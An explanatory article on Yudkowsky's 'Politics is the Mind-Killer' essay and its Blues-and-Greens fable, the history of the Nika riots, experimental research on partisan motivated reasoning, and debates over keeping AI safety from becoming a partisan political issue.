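# "Politics is the Mind-Killer", the Blues and Greens, and warnings against making AI safety a party issue

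## Who were the Blues and Greens, and what did Yudkowsky use them to show?

"Politics is the mind-killer" is a slogan from a short essay that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 18 February 2007. It means that people reason worse once a question becomes a contest between political camps. Yudkowsky usually called such camps "Blues" and "Greens", after the two main chariot-racing factions of the late Roman Empire. People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, came to use both the slogan and the colours commonly. Some of them later cited the slogan when arguing that AI safety should not belong to one political party.

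Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In 2006 he began writing about human reasoning on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The forum LessWrong grew out of that blog in 2009 and now hosts those essays.

The chariot factions come from Yudkowsky's *A Fable of Science and Politics*, which LessWrong's *Blues & Greens (metaphor)* page dates to 23 December 2006. *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, his 2007 essay on how political examples harm discussions of reasoning, uses only the colours. It refers to "color politics" and "those hated Greens" but never mentions a chariot. Yudkowsky returned to the history on 1 January 2008 in "The Two-Party Swindle", which a blog reposted in 2013 as *Once a politician gets you to identify with them*. None of the three essays names the Nika riots of January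 532, the factions' most famous act, in which Blues and Greens fought on the same side.

### The fable

Yudkowsky opens the fable with two quotations. The sixth-century historian Procopius wrote that members of the factions felt for one another "a hostility which has no cause", stronger than ties of marriage, friendship or blood. Edward Gibbon, in the eighteenth century, added that candidates for civil or church office needed a faction's support. Yudkowsky then explains that the factions were sports fans and moves straight to an imaginary future.

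In that future a whole society has fled underground and sealed the entrances. Its people know the surface only from scraps of paper, one of which describes the sky as "cerulean". Some take the word to mean blue and others green, and this disagreement has divided them into two camps. The camps now keep a truce after a long period of open violence, but nearly every public question still has a Blue and a Green answer. Blues want to tax incomes and tighten the marriage laws, while Greens want to tax merchants' sales and make divorce easier. Blues are strong in the city centres, while outlying farmers and water-sellers tend to be Green. Blues believe the Earth is a sphere at the centre of the universe, and Greens believe it is a flat rock circling something called a Sun, so each camp is half right. None of these opinions follows from any other, and people adopt the whole set because they belong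 to a camp.

Then a small earthquake strikes while six sightseers are in the upper caverns, and one of them follows a draught of strange air up a passage to the surface. Yudkowsky tells this moment six times, each time with a different member of the party coming out under a blue sky.

- Aditya, a Blue, smiles with hatred. She thinks of every Green who ever argued with her or competed with her for promotion, and declares the truce over. To her the fact is a weapon.
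- Barron, a Green, remembers a massacre of Greens by a Blue army and screams at the sky for taking the enemy's side.
- Charles, a Blue, is a professor who has taught that both views deserve equal respect. He fears what people will make of the discovery and decides to come back alone and block the passage.
- Daria, a Green, forces herself to accept what she sees. She concludes that she must now be a Blue, and grieves for the friends and family she expects to lose.
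- Eddin, a Green, laughs at the stupidity of all those wars over a plain physical fact. He too starts wondering how to keep the news from blowing up the world.
- Ferris, to whom Yudkowsky gives no colour, says "Oh, so that's what color it is" and goes exploring.

Yudkowsky draws no moral, but the story's order and tone make a model of Ferris, who learns one thing about the world and becomes curious about the rest of it. Aditya and Barron treat the sky's color as a move in the old fight. Charles and Eddin take a more detached view of the fight but still think mainly about its consequences. Daria is the hardest case because she does something people usually praise by changing her mind even though it is very painful. Her mistake is to treat a fact about the sky as a reason to switch sides, as though a blue sky also settled the marriage laws.

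Readers argued about this under the post. One thought Daria's attitude was healthier than Ferris's, but withdrew the defence more than four years later after deciding that her worries about family and friends were a separate problem from the colour of the sky. Another predicted that Aditya would kill Ferris on sight but cautiously welcome Daria as an ally. The complaint about Ferris is fair, because Ferris's attitude does nothing for the people below, who will hear of the sky from somebody like Aditya if they hear of it at all. The first person to comment on the post, who approved of Ferris, conceded a version of this point, saying that people who find the answer leave the conversation, which may be one reason settled questions stay in dispute.

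The fable leaves out denial, since all six characters see blue and admit it to themselves. One reader added a seventh, Loretta the Green, who looks up, sees that the thing above her is blue, and concludes that it cannot be the sky. This kind of denial is probably more common in real politics than Barron's despair. Charles matters a good deal for what came later, because his fear that a true finding will start a fight between the camps is close to the fear of people who want to keep a cause out of party politics. Yudkowsky plainly thinks that hiding the finding is the wrong response to that fear.

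### The factions in history

Roman chariot racing had four teams, the Reds, Whites, Greens and Blues. By the sixth century, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Blue versus Green*, the Greens had absorbed the Reds and the Blues had absorbed the Whites. In Constantinople the teams raced in the Hippodrome, beside the imperial palace, and the emperor watched from a box that he could enter from his own rooms. The races were therefore one of the few occasions on which ordinary people could address their ruler, and they chanted for pardons and for the removal of officials. According to Geoffrey Greatrex's *Nika riot reappraisal*, most emperors listened and would spare a criminal or even execute a minister whom the crowd hated.

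Emperors also took sides. Theodosius II favoured the Greens and rearranged the seating for their benefit, as Antigone's *Chariot-Racing Hooliganism* (2021) recounts. His successor Marcian barred Greens from public office. Anastasius, who became emperor in 491, tried to stay neutral and then backed the Reds, who had few supporters. Justinian supported the Blues.

Historians disagree about what else divided the colours. For a long time, most treated the factions as something like political parties. They thought the Blues represented the upper classes and religious orthodoxy, and the Greens represented the common people and the Monophysites, Christians who held that Christ had a single nature. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's fable repeated the religious half of this account. Alan Cameron rejected all of it in *Circus Factions* (1976). He argued that the factions were mainly supporters of racing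 teams, and that the races could arouse murderous passions even without religious or class divisions.

Cameron's account became the standard one, though some scholars now think he went too far. Robert Main's *Mob Politics* (2013), a University of Ottawa thesis supervised by Greatrex, builds on work by Wolf Liebeschuetz and Peter Bell to argue that the factions did have a political role. LessWrong's definition, that the teams "differed in nothing but the team colors", follows Cameron without qualification. It is also hard to reconcile with the line from Gibbon at the head of the fable, because if a career in office depended on a faction, membership had some value, however arbitrary the colours were originally.

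### The Nika riots

J. B. Bury's *History of the Later Roman Empire* (1923) gives a day-by-day account of the rising. Justinian had protected the Blues while his uncle Justin was emperor, but after taking the throne in 527 he ordered officials everywhere to punish both factions impartially. After a deadly riot, Eudaemon, the prefect of Constantinople, found seven men guilty of murder and sentenced four to be beheaded and three to be hanged. On Saturday 10 January 532, the hangman tried twice to hang two of the men, a Blue and a Green, but both times they fell to the ground alive. Monks from a nearby monastery rowed them across the Golden Horn to a church with the right of asylum, and the prefect sent soldiers to guard it.

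The following Tuesday was a race day. Both factions begged Justinian to pardon the two men, but he gave no answer. At the twenty-second race the crowd heard a new cry, "Long live the humane Greens and Blues!" The factions then agreed on a common watchword, *nika* ("conquer"), which they normally shouted to charioteers. That evening they went to the prefect's headquarters to ask what he meant to do with the fugitives. When he too gave no answer, they broke open the prison, killed some of the officials and set fire to the building. They then burned the palace entrance, and the fire also destroyed the Senate house and the church of St Sophia.

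On Wednesday Justinian ordered more races, and the crowd responded by starting fires at the northern end of the Hippodrome. Besides a pardon, it now demanded the dismissal of Eudaemon, of the emperor's chief legal officer Tribonian, and of John the Cappadocian, who ran the tax system. Justinian replaced all three. Bury thought this would have satisfied the leaders of the Blues and Greens if the decision had been theirs alone. But the city was full of country people whom John's taxes had ruined, and some senators wanted a different emperor.

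Justinian next turned to force. His palace guards would not act, so he relied on perhaps 1,500 men under two generals, Belisarius and Mundus. Belisarius attacked the crowd but failed to break it. The rioters went looking for Probus, a nephew of the former emperor Anastasius, to proclaim him emperor. When they found that he had left town, they burned down his house. On Saturday the soldiers set fire to a building that rioters had occupied, and a north wind carried the flames along the main street towards the Forum of Constantine. At nightfall Justinian, suspecting treachery, sent most of the senators out of the palace. Among them were two other nephews of Anastasius, Hypatius and Pompeius, who protested that they did not want to leave him.

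On Sunday 18 January, Justinian stood in the imperial box with the gospels in his hands and swore to grant an amnesty. Much of the crowd shouted that he was lying. People took Hypatius from his house despite his wife's pleas, crowned him with a gold chain and put him in the emperor's seat. In the palace, Justinian was ready to escape by sea, but according to Procopius, the empress Theodora shamed the council into staying.

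Justinian broke the alliance by sending the eunuch Narses into the Hippodrome with money to win back the Blues. In Bury's reconstruction, Narses could remind them that Justinian had favoured them in the past and suggest that Hypatius, like his uncle, would protect the Greens. While the crowd quarrelled, Belisarius and Mundus led their troops in by separate gates and cut down the people packed inside. Procopius put the dead at more than 30,000 and the chronicler John Malalas at about 35,000. John Lydus, a civil servant of the time, gave 50,000, which Bury thought exaggerated. If Procopius is right, the soldiers may have killed a tenth of the city's population in an afternoon. Justinian had Hypatius and Pompeius put to death the next day and banished eighteen senators.

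The story of the gold comes from Malalas. Procopius does not mention it, although he served on Belisarius's staff and was well placed to know. Bury accepted the story despite this omission.

### What caused the rising

Even the witnesses disagreed about the cause. Marcellinus, a chronicler who had once worked for Justinian, blamed a conspiracy by the nephews of Anastasius and left out the popular anger. John Lydus left out the attempt to crown Hypatius and attributed everything to hatred of John the Cappadocian. Bury combined these accounts into a sequence in which a faction riot grew into a popular revolt, which disaffected senators then turned into an attempt to replace Justinian.

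Greatrex (1997), in *The Nika riot*, is more sceptical about the plot. He argues that eighteen senators are few, and that a riot that grows by chance can look planned afterwards. He also warns against making too much of John's taxes, since John had held office for less than a year. In his view, the rising began as the kind of faction business Constantinople had seen many times, and it is so prominent in the histories partly because so many accounts of it survive. He attributes the bloodshed mainly to Justinian's conduct, which swung between silence, concession and force. Cameron had reached a similar verdict, calling the affair "a sorry tale of vacillation and misjudgement".

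Other historians explain the riot differently. Mischa Meier suggested in 2003 that Justinian may have provoked it on purpose to expose rivals such as Hypatius. Rene Pfeilschifter thinks this too radical. Clemens Koehn (2023) emphasises how military the rioters had become. They searched for weapons, and some 250 Greens marched on the palace in armour. He also thinks Justinian may really have left the palace for a time, and that the final attack was more a hasty response to the Blues' change of heart than a careful plan. Kevin Feeney (2026) compares Justinian with modern autocrats. Emperors encouraged organised crowds because their chanting made a reign look legitimate, but the same crowds could use that power against the emperor.

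The people on this list disagree about Justinian, the senators, the taxes and the organisation of the crowd, but none of them traces the disaster to Blues hating Greens.

### How well the analogy holds

Procopius's phrase about causeless hostility fits how the factions usually behaved. Cameron, whom Greatrex quotes, described the typical faction riot as "a battle between the two colours" rather than a protest. Smithsonian magazine reports that Greens ambushed Blues in Constantinople in 501 and killed 3,000 of them. It also claims that the rivalry was only a memory within a few years of 532, but Bury's notes list disturbances in 547, 548, 551, 562 and 563, and a two-day fight between the Blues and Greens in 559. The factions kept fighting even after a massacre had killed members of both, which if anything supports Yudkowsky's point.

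Even so, "no cause" is too strong. One emperor shut Greens out of office and another let Blues off their crimes, so Greens had reasons to resent the Blues beyond the colour of their tunics. Procopius was also not a neutral observer. The passage Yudkowsky quotes comes near the start of Procopius's chapter on the Nika riots, and Procopius's employer commanded the troops who ended them.

Rioters from both factions burned much of the centre while they were allies, and soldiers burned a good part of the rest, so the rising is a poor example of two tribes wrecking a city through hatred of each other. The factions united over two condemned men, one from each colour, and then took up complaints about officials. If Malalas is right, the government broke the alliance by paying one side and playing on its fear of the other. Imperial troops then did most of the killing. Greatrex notes another such alliance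 in 555, when Samaritans under pressure from Justinian formed a joint Green-Blue faction.

The events of 532 fit "The Two-Party Swindle" much better than the fable. In that essay, Yudkowsky compares voters to football fans. Blue fans cheer for better seats and Green fans for cheaper tickets, but the seats get harder and the tickets more expensive whoever wins. When a Blue fan complains, the other Blues accuse him of helping the Greens. Yudkowsky argues that the division that should concern the fans is the one between the stands and the field, and that politicians benefit when voters don't notice it. For five days in January 532, the Blues and Greens did notice it. Bury imagines that Narses was sent to make the Blues think of themselves as Blues again.

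Yudkowsky had the material for this comparison. "The Two-Party Swindle" begins with the Robbers Cave experiment, in which researchers at a summer camp split 22 similar boys into two groups that were soon raiding each other's cabins. Three weeks earlier, he had described how the experiment ended. The feud eased when both groups had to clear a blocked water supply and restart a stalled truck, and LessWrong's summary of *The Robbers Cave Experiment* attributes the peace to a common enemy. He did not connect that ending with Constantinople. The comparison would have been imperfect anyway because, if Bury is right about the senators, some of the people urging the crowd on against the emperor belonged to the ruling class and had their own candidate for the throne.

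## What does "Politics is the Mind-Killer" claim, and does the evidence support it?

*Politics is the Mind-Killer* makes a claim about people today, which doesn't depend on what the chariot fans of Constantinople were really fighting about. The essay is only a few hundred words long and reports no experiments, so the evidence for or against the claim has to come from elsewhere.

### The argument

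Yudkowsky begins by arguing that politics was a matter of life and death while humans were evolving, and that it also affected people's wealth, allies and chances of finding a mate. Taking the wrong side in an argument could get a person killed. People who argue about the minimum wage today face no such danger, but in his view they still have the instincts of ancestors who did.

Yudkowsky then says that people treat arguments as soldiers. Once they know which side they are on, they feel obliged to support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to help the enemy. Suppose someone who favours a higher minimum wage hears an ally quote a figure she knows is wrong. Correcting it would leave her other reasons untouched, but it would feel like stabbing one of her own soldiers in the back, so she keeps quiet. He thinks even scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work can behave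 like this once a question has a Blue answer and a Green one. Psychologists can test this claim, because it implies that the same person will handle the same evidence worse when the subject is political.

Yudkowsky's advice is narrower than his title suggests. He advises people making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from contemporary politics if possible, because readers who are angry about the example will miss the point. If the point is itself about politics, he suggests using a distant case, such as Louis XVI in the French Revolution.

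### The Nixon diamond

To show what a bad example looks like, Yudkowsky uses one from artificial intelligence. Textbooks call it the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its usual diagram. In his wording, all Quakers are pacifists, all Republicans are not pacifists, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. The problem is to decide whether Nixon is a pacifist.

The puzzle belongs to the study of nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. This never happens in ordinary deductive logic, but it does in everyday reasoning. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly, then withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Researchers wanted to give computers rules for reasoning this way. The penguin case is easy because all penguins are birds, so the rule about penguins is more specific and overrides the rule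 about birds.

The Nixon example is harder. If the premises mean "all", they contradict each other as soon as one person belongs to both groups, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The puzzle makes sense only if the rules are defaults, meaning that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. Neither group contains the other, so neither rule is more specific. A program that applies the Quaker rule first will conclude that Nixon is a pacifist, which blocks the Republican rule, while one that applies the Republican rule first will conclude the opposite. Each result is internally consistent, and the designer has to decide whether the program should pick one or give no answer.

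The same problem can be shown without Nixon. A student who owns a yacht raises it too, since students are normally short of money and yacht owners normally are not. Yudkowsky complains that the political example distracts readers from the logic and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses. He adds in a footnote that he is neither a Republican nor a Democrat. He suspects that whoever chose the example could not resist a dig at "those hated Greens", but he gives no evidence for this. Nixon may have been chosen simply because he was famous and really did belong to both groups. The example may still distract a Republican student, whatever the motive for choosing it.

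### What Yudkowsky did not recommend

Yudkowsky calls politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality". He writes that he is not asking anyone to be apolitical, or even to adopt Wikipedia's neutral point of view. He thinks someone writing about an attempt to ban evolution from schools should go ahead and discuss it, but should not blame the whole Republican Party, even if the party really is to blame. Some readers may be Republicans who think the fault lies with a few rogues. This is the closest he comes in the essay to advice about keeping a cause from belonging to one party, and it concerns courtesy towards readers more than political strategy.

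Yudkowsky goes further in one sentence, where he writes that politics is a terrible domain for learning or discussing rationality "unless all the discussants are already rational", a condition that nobody meets if it is taken literally.

### From advice to norm

Yudkowsky told writers to keep politics out of discussions of other things. LessWrong broadened this advice into a norm of being wary of discussing politics itself. Its wiki page *Mind-killer* applies the word to any topic that tends to produce extremely biased discussions, and states that the site "tries to avoid particular political disputes". The page gives several reasons: political disputes concern matters that people fight over physically or that governments enforce, readers would bring their existing loyalties, and partisans might join the site to look for recruits.

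The norm was once a little stricter. An earlier version of Nesov's *Mind-Killer*, recorded in the page's edit history, stated that the site "does not concern itself with" such disputes at all. LessWrong's wiki page on Blues and Greens partly defends ordinary politics, allowing that a contest between factions, with rules of order and standards of evidence, may be the only way to bring some deliberation into a violent domain.

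The slogan became even broader outside the forum. The columnist Gene Healy used it to argue that politics makes people worse, in an article that a LessWrong user reposted as *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*. He compared the urge to pick a team and denounce the enemy with the urge to gorge on sugar and fat.

### Objections on LessWrong

In *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* (January 2012), a user called thomblake argued that the site had drifted from the essay's meaning. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had warned against using political examples in discussions that were not about politics. He thought a post that was about politics and relevant to rationality should not be downvoted merely because someone could quote the slogan. He counted himself among those who might have taken the original message too far, and suggested a separate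 thread for political discussion.

Several readers agreed with him about the essay but still wanted the norm. One called the norm among the best things about the site, and warned that people who expect their political point to start a useful discussion are probably wrong. Another predicted that a politics thread would not contain the problem, because people would learn who was Blue or Green and vote accordingly on every other subject. But one reader complained that a vocal group also treated feminism, the purpose of juries and the choice between democracy and authoritarianism as off limits, which made some real problems very hard to discuss.

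One defender of the norm said the site could make exceptions if it really needed to. His first example was a bill in the US Congress to regulate research on "friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be safe and beneficial.

Rob Bensinger proposed a new slogan in *Politics is hard mode* (2014), starting from objections Miri Mogilevsky had made on Facebook. She thought it odd to single out politics, since psychologists had recently split into camps over failed replications of well-known studies. She asked whether describing being a woman at mostly male gatherings counted as "politics". She also noted that if only fully rational people may discuss politics together, everyone else has to think about it alone, without help from those best placed to give it. Most of all, she disliked how people used the phrase "politics is the mind-killer", which she usually met as a sneer in comment threads. Her opinion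 of the idea improved a lot once she read the essay.

Yudkowsky answered that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have expressed his meaning better than "politics". He had not been thinking of problems a local group can deal with itself. Bensinger did not think this settled the matter, because local disputes can also split people into factions. He added that partisans may disagree about what is political, since people often see the status quo as neutral and only objections to it as political.

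Bensinger's alternative, "politics is hard mode", borrows a term from video games. It suggests that political topics differ from others in degree, and that their difficulty depends on who is talking. It is also less insulting than telling people that something has killed their minds. He said he was not trying to get anyone to talk about politics more.

Critics expected this result anyway. One wrote that the natural response to "hard mode" is "Bring it on!" Drivers who shut their eyes soon hit a tree and learn from it, he argued, but people can reason badly about politics all their lives and conclude that everybody else is wrong. The blog Slate Star Codex published its own page-view figures for 2014. Posts on race and gender had a median of about 8,000 views. The most controversial political rants had about 16,000, roughly five times as many as posts on rationality. These figures show that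 political quarrels attract attention, which is a good reason for a small forum to limit them, but they don't show that politics makes anyone reason worse.

### Does party loyalty distort reasoning?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) ran the best-known test, described in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what the numbers meant. Some participants read that the study tested a skin cream, and others read that it compared cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Every version used the same numbers, but the researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that half should have concluded that the cream or ban worked and half that it made things worse.

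Yu and Opfer (2024), who reused the problem in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers. In one version they look like this, with the percentages added here:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

The table supports gun control because crime rose in a smaller proportion of cities with a ban (223 of 298, or about 75%) than of cities without one (107 of 128, or about 84%). A hasty reader compares 223 with the 75 cities with a ban where crime fell, or with the 107 cities without a ban where it rose, and concludes that the ban made things worse. Swapping the headings reverses the correct conclusion.

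59% of the participants got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, people who scored well on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers) did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. When it was about guns, both liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did better if the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 points for people with high numeracy. They attributed the gap to skilled partisans accepting the hasty answer when they like it and doing the arithmetic only when they don't, which they called "motivated numeracy".

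If that is right, Yudkowsky's remark about level-headed scientists was too mild, because the people best at reasoning would be the most divided. But this part of the result has not held up well. Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), and a later review, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), lists their findings as mixed. The review counts one successful independent replication, six failures and three mixed results.

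Those labels depend on what a replication has to show, and researchers don't all agree on that. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans a similar problem about immigration. They reported reproducing the effect, though they did not find more polarisation among the highly numerate. Stagnaro and his co-authors list the published version as a failed replication.

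Kahan and Peters argued that replications may have failed because they used small, unrepresentative samples. To address this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested a representative sample of 2,355 Americans on five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved their accuracy about equally whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half showed the larger bias, but the difference was not statistically significant.

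Another possible explanation is that people were following their earlier beliefs about the policy, not their party. A person who has good reason to think that gun bans fail may distrust a table that suggests otherwise. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for these beliefs, the effect of politics shrank only slightly, to 8.1 points. But Yu and Opfer, who studied 1,000 adults recruited online, found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by their earlier opinion of gun control and not when they sorted them by political identity.

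Yu and Opfer also showed the data as shaded lines of equal length, which made the proportions visible. Accuracy was 75% higher than with the table, and the improvement did not depend on whether the topic was political or whether participants liked the answer. Much of the error in these experiments therefore comes from the difficulty of comparing fractions.

Party loyalty distorts reasoning, at least on this task, but "mind-killer" is a considerable exaggeration. In the largest of these studies, it lowered accuracy by about nine points, and people who were good with numbers still read evidence they disliked more accurately than people who weren't. All the participants worked alone, so the experiments give no direct evidence about what happens when people argue on a forum, which is what LessWrong's norm is for.

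### Beliefs and cheerleading

Partisans may also say things in surveys that they do not believe, much as fans cheer for a losing team. John Bullock and colleagues tested this in "Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics" (2015). They asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, and offered some of them small payments for answering correctly or for admitting that they did not know. The payments sharply narrowed the gap between the parties. Since a payment cannot teach anyone a fact, many of these people must have known a better answer than the one they would have given unpaid, or known that they were guessing.

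It is harder to say how much of the bias in the table experiments is cheerleading. Kahan and his co-authors argued that their participants had not simply ignored the numbers and given their side's answer. If they had, people with low numeracy would have done as well as anyone when that answer was correct, and they did not. This shows that some people were trying to read the table. Others may still have been cheering, and even a minority doing so could produce a nine-point gap.

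The distinction between belief and cheering matters less than it may seem for the claim that arguments are soldiers, because a person can defend a bad argument without believing it. In the 2012 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter claimed that this is sometimes sensible. He imagined a crowd wondering whether some birds are an omen against throwing heretics to the lions. An unbeliever in the crowd would do better to praise the omen than to explain that omens are nonsense. Another reader accepted the example but worried that people who defend their allies' false claims for long enough will come to believe them. Bullock's payments could reveal what people believed on the day of the survey, but not whether years of cheering had changed those beliefs.

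### The evolutionary explanation

None of these experiments tests Yudkowsky's story about ancestral politics. The Robbers Cave experiment shows that hostility between groups can start easily, which fits the story but does not explain how people came to be this way. Better evidence would show, for example, that political quarrels in small societies were often fatal and that people who argued loyally for their side tended to survive them. Yudkowsky offers no such evidence and calls the evolutionary reasons obvious. His advice about examples does not depend on the evolutionary story, since a political example can distract readers wherever their feelings come from.

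Kahan and colleagues explain the same behaviour by present-day incentives. One citizen's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but a citizen who disagrees with their group can lose the trust of friends, and sometimes work. It therefore makes sense for each person to believe what their group believes, even though everyone suffers when the whole public does so. This explanation and the evolutionary one could both be true, but this one more precisely limits the danger to the very few factual questions on which people's answers show loyalty to a group. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for instance, and people at all levels of scientific knowledge generally accept the evidence on such questions.

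Kahan and his co-authors concluded that better education would not end disputes like the one over guns, and that the remedy was to keep factual positions from becoming badges of group membership. The later results weaken the case against education, because numeracy did help people read unwelcome evidence. But across the five topics that Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand studied, it did not narrow the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers.

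## Why do people warn against AI safety becoming a party issue, and what do critics answer?

Kahan and his co-authors objected to badges of group membership because these distort reasoning. People who warn against AI safety becoming a party issue usually have a more practical concern: whether governments will pass the laws they think are necessary. This concern differs from the one in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, because a party can reason badly and still pass a good AI law. Experiments on partisan reasoning therefore can't show that a cause does better with support from both parties, and evidence for that has to come from political history.

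### Who gives the warning

AE Studio, a software company that also researches alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), used the slogan to argue for political engagement in November 2024, just after Donald Trump won the presidential election. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, it reminded readers that "politics is the mind-killer" and asked them to plan for the possibility that Trump would be president when AI reached human-level general ability. It wanted people who disliked Trump to lobby his party anyway.

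Other writers give a similar warning without using the slogan. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas fear that opinions about AI will split into two hostile camps, and they say the same kind of split made climate change and Covid-19 harder to deal with. Their *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024) discusses the quarrel between "AI ethics" researchers, who concentrate on harms AI already causes, and "AI safety" researchers. *The current AI strategic landscape*, written from a left-wing perspective, predicts "a lot of trouble" if AI safety becomes a contest between left and right.

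These warnings rarely mention the Blues and Greens, and they seem never to mention the Nika riots. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, mentions a "Blue tribe" and a "Grey tribe", but these are later terms from the blog Slate Star Codex. Blue refers to the American left, and Grey to the more libertarian culture of many programmers and rationalists.

### How a party split could block AI laws

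The strategic argument starts from the belief that AI companies will not make their systems safe enough unless the law requires it. In the United States, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and treaties need two-thirds, so a lasting law usually needs some support from both parties. If the Democrats made AI safety one of their causes, Republican voters would start to treat a person's opinion of it as a sign of party loyalty, and Republican politicians who supported it would risk losing their seats. Their party would then block the bills. A Democratic president could still issue executive orders, but the next Republican president could cancel them. The same could happen with the parties reversed.

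In the worst case, the party opposed to AI safety would hold power when AI became most dangerous. Campaigners on slower problems can hope for a better result at the next election, but many people in AI safety expect the decisive years to fall within one or two presidential terms.

A party split is not always so damaging. American politicians treated gun control mainly as a question of crime prevention until the late 1970s. In 1977 the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and guns became a matter of political identity. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others have expanded background checks, but many supporters of both parties want to stop people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns. The harm to AI safety would depend on how much legislation AI safety needs. A duty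 to report accidents might survive a party split, but a strict licensing system or an international treaty probably would not.

### Environmentalism and the ozone layer

The main precedent is American environmentalism. Jeffrey Heninger examined it in *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a report for the research group AI Impacts, and *Environmentalism's Partisanship* summarises the report. Environmentalism was popular before it was partisan, and in the 1980s prominent conservatives such as Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher supported it. Heninger attributes the partisan split more to particular people's decisions than to ideology or the structure of American politics. Climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Democrats, especially Al Gore, and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen.

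Badly designed policies made environmentalism more partisan. The Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in 1993 that exempted favoured industries, then backed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 although the Senate had already unanimously rejected its approach. These fights gave fossil fuel companies a chance to ally with Republicans. By Heninger's account, partisanship did not make environmentalism more popular. Congress passed fewer major environmental laws, and presidents kept reversing one another's policies.

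*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, in the style of an academic referee's report, recommends rejection. The reviewer accepts that Heninger documents the growing division well, but finds little evidence that environmentalists caused it, unless Gore and Bill Clinton count as part of the movement. The reviewer also wants more detail on what environmentalists should have done differently. The reviewer suggests instead that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had incompatible interests and were each powerful enough to win a party's backing. On this view, the fight began in the 1990s because politicians first proposed policies that seriously threatened the companies' profits then.

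This explanation fits the timing as well as Heninger's does. His best evidence against it is that environmentalism stayed much less partisan in some European and East Asian democracies. The reviewer finds this fairly persuasive, but doubts that we can learn much about a country as unusual as the United States from other countries. The American case shows that a popular cause can become partisan within a decade or two, but it is much weaker evidence that better alliances would have prevented this.

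Protecting the ozone layer, by contrast, never became a lasting dispute between the American parties. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the layer. The damage was clear and immediate, and advocates could present it as both a moral issue and a technical problem. Industry also helped work out a solution.

Some people who want to keep AI safety out of party politics take the success with ozone as a model. They recommend standard tests of AI systems and a confidential database of accidents, so that both parties start from the same facts. But AI researchers still disagree about how large the danger is. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the banned products, whereas AI companies might have to delay or restrict their main product. The ozone effort may therefore have succeeded more because there was little conflict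 of interests than because of how advocates described the problem.

### The proposed remedies

AE Studio proposes recruiting more conservatives to AI safety. In its survey of alignment researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good), fewer than 2% described themselves as conservative. It argues that preventing AI from disempowering humanity is conservative in the most basic sense, since it preserves what earlier generations built. It also argues that alignment is part of American technological leadership, because a country cannot benefit from an AI system it does not control.

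According to AE Studio, Republican staff became concerned once they understood how little developers know about the inner workings of their models, and some lawmakers liked the idea of a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AE Studio advises against faking allegiance and thinks more real conservatives should do this work. This all comes from AE Studio's description of its own lobbying, and it acknowledges in a footnote that it was promoting the kind of research it does.

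The conservative version of the argument also changes what the movement asks for. AE Studio says this version does not require slowing AI progress, and it wants the United States to lead China in both capability and safety. Someone who thinks a race with China is the main danger would gain little from winning Republicans over on those terms. One reader made this point in a satirical dialogue between two drivers playing chicken, one of whom insists that good steering will save him. Politicians may also notice when advocates change their arguments to suit the audience. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warns in his newsletter *Threading the Needle* that obvious opportunism can hurt the cause with both parties.

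Another remedy is to keep AI safety out of existing culture-war disputes. Many Americans associate AI ethics with the left because it deals with subjects such as biased algorithms. Some advocates therefore want AI safety to stay separate from that field without being hostile to it. Bristow and colleagues would rather bring the two fields together in shared institutions and projects. They also want more "surprising validators", people who say publicly when they agree with the other side. It would be hard to follow both pieces of advice, since working closely with AI ethics researchers would link AI safety to the left, as the first group fears.

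Heninger mainly advises making allies in both parties, and continuing to try after a split has begun. He suggests that Gore could have made the 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* less divisive by working with a Republican such as John McCain. *Politics is an EA blindspot*, a post from August 2025, similarly recommends being bipartisan instead of nonpartisan, with advocates and donors in each party, as corporations and the cryptocurrency industry have. This would require many more committed Republicans than the movement has, and the post offers no solution to that.

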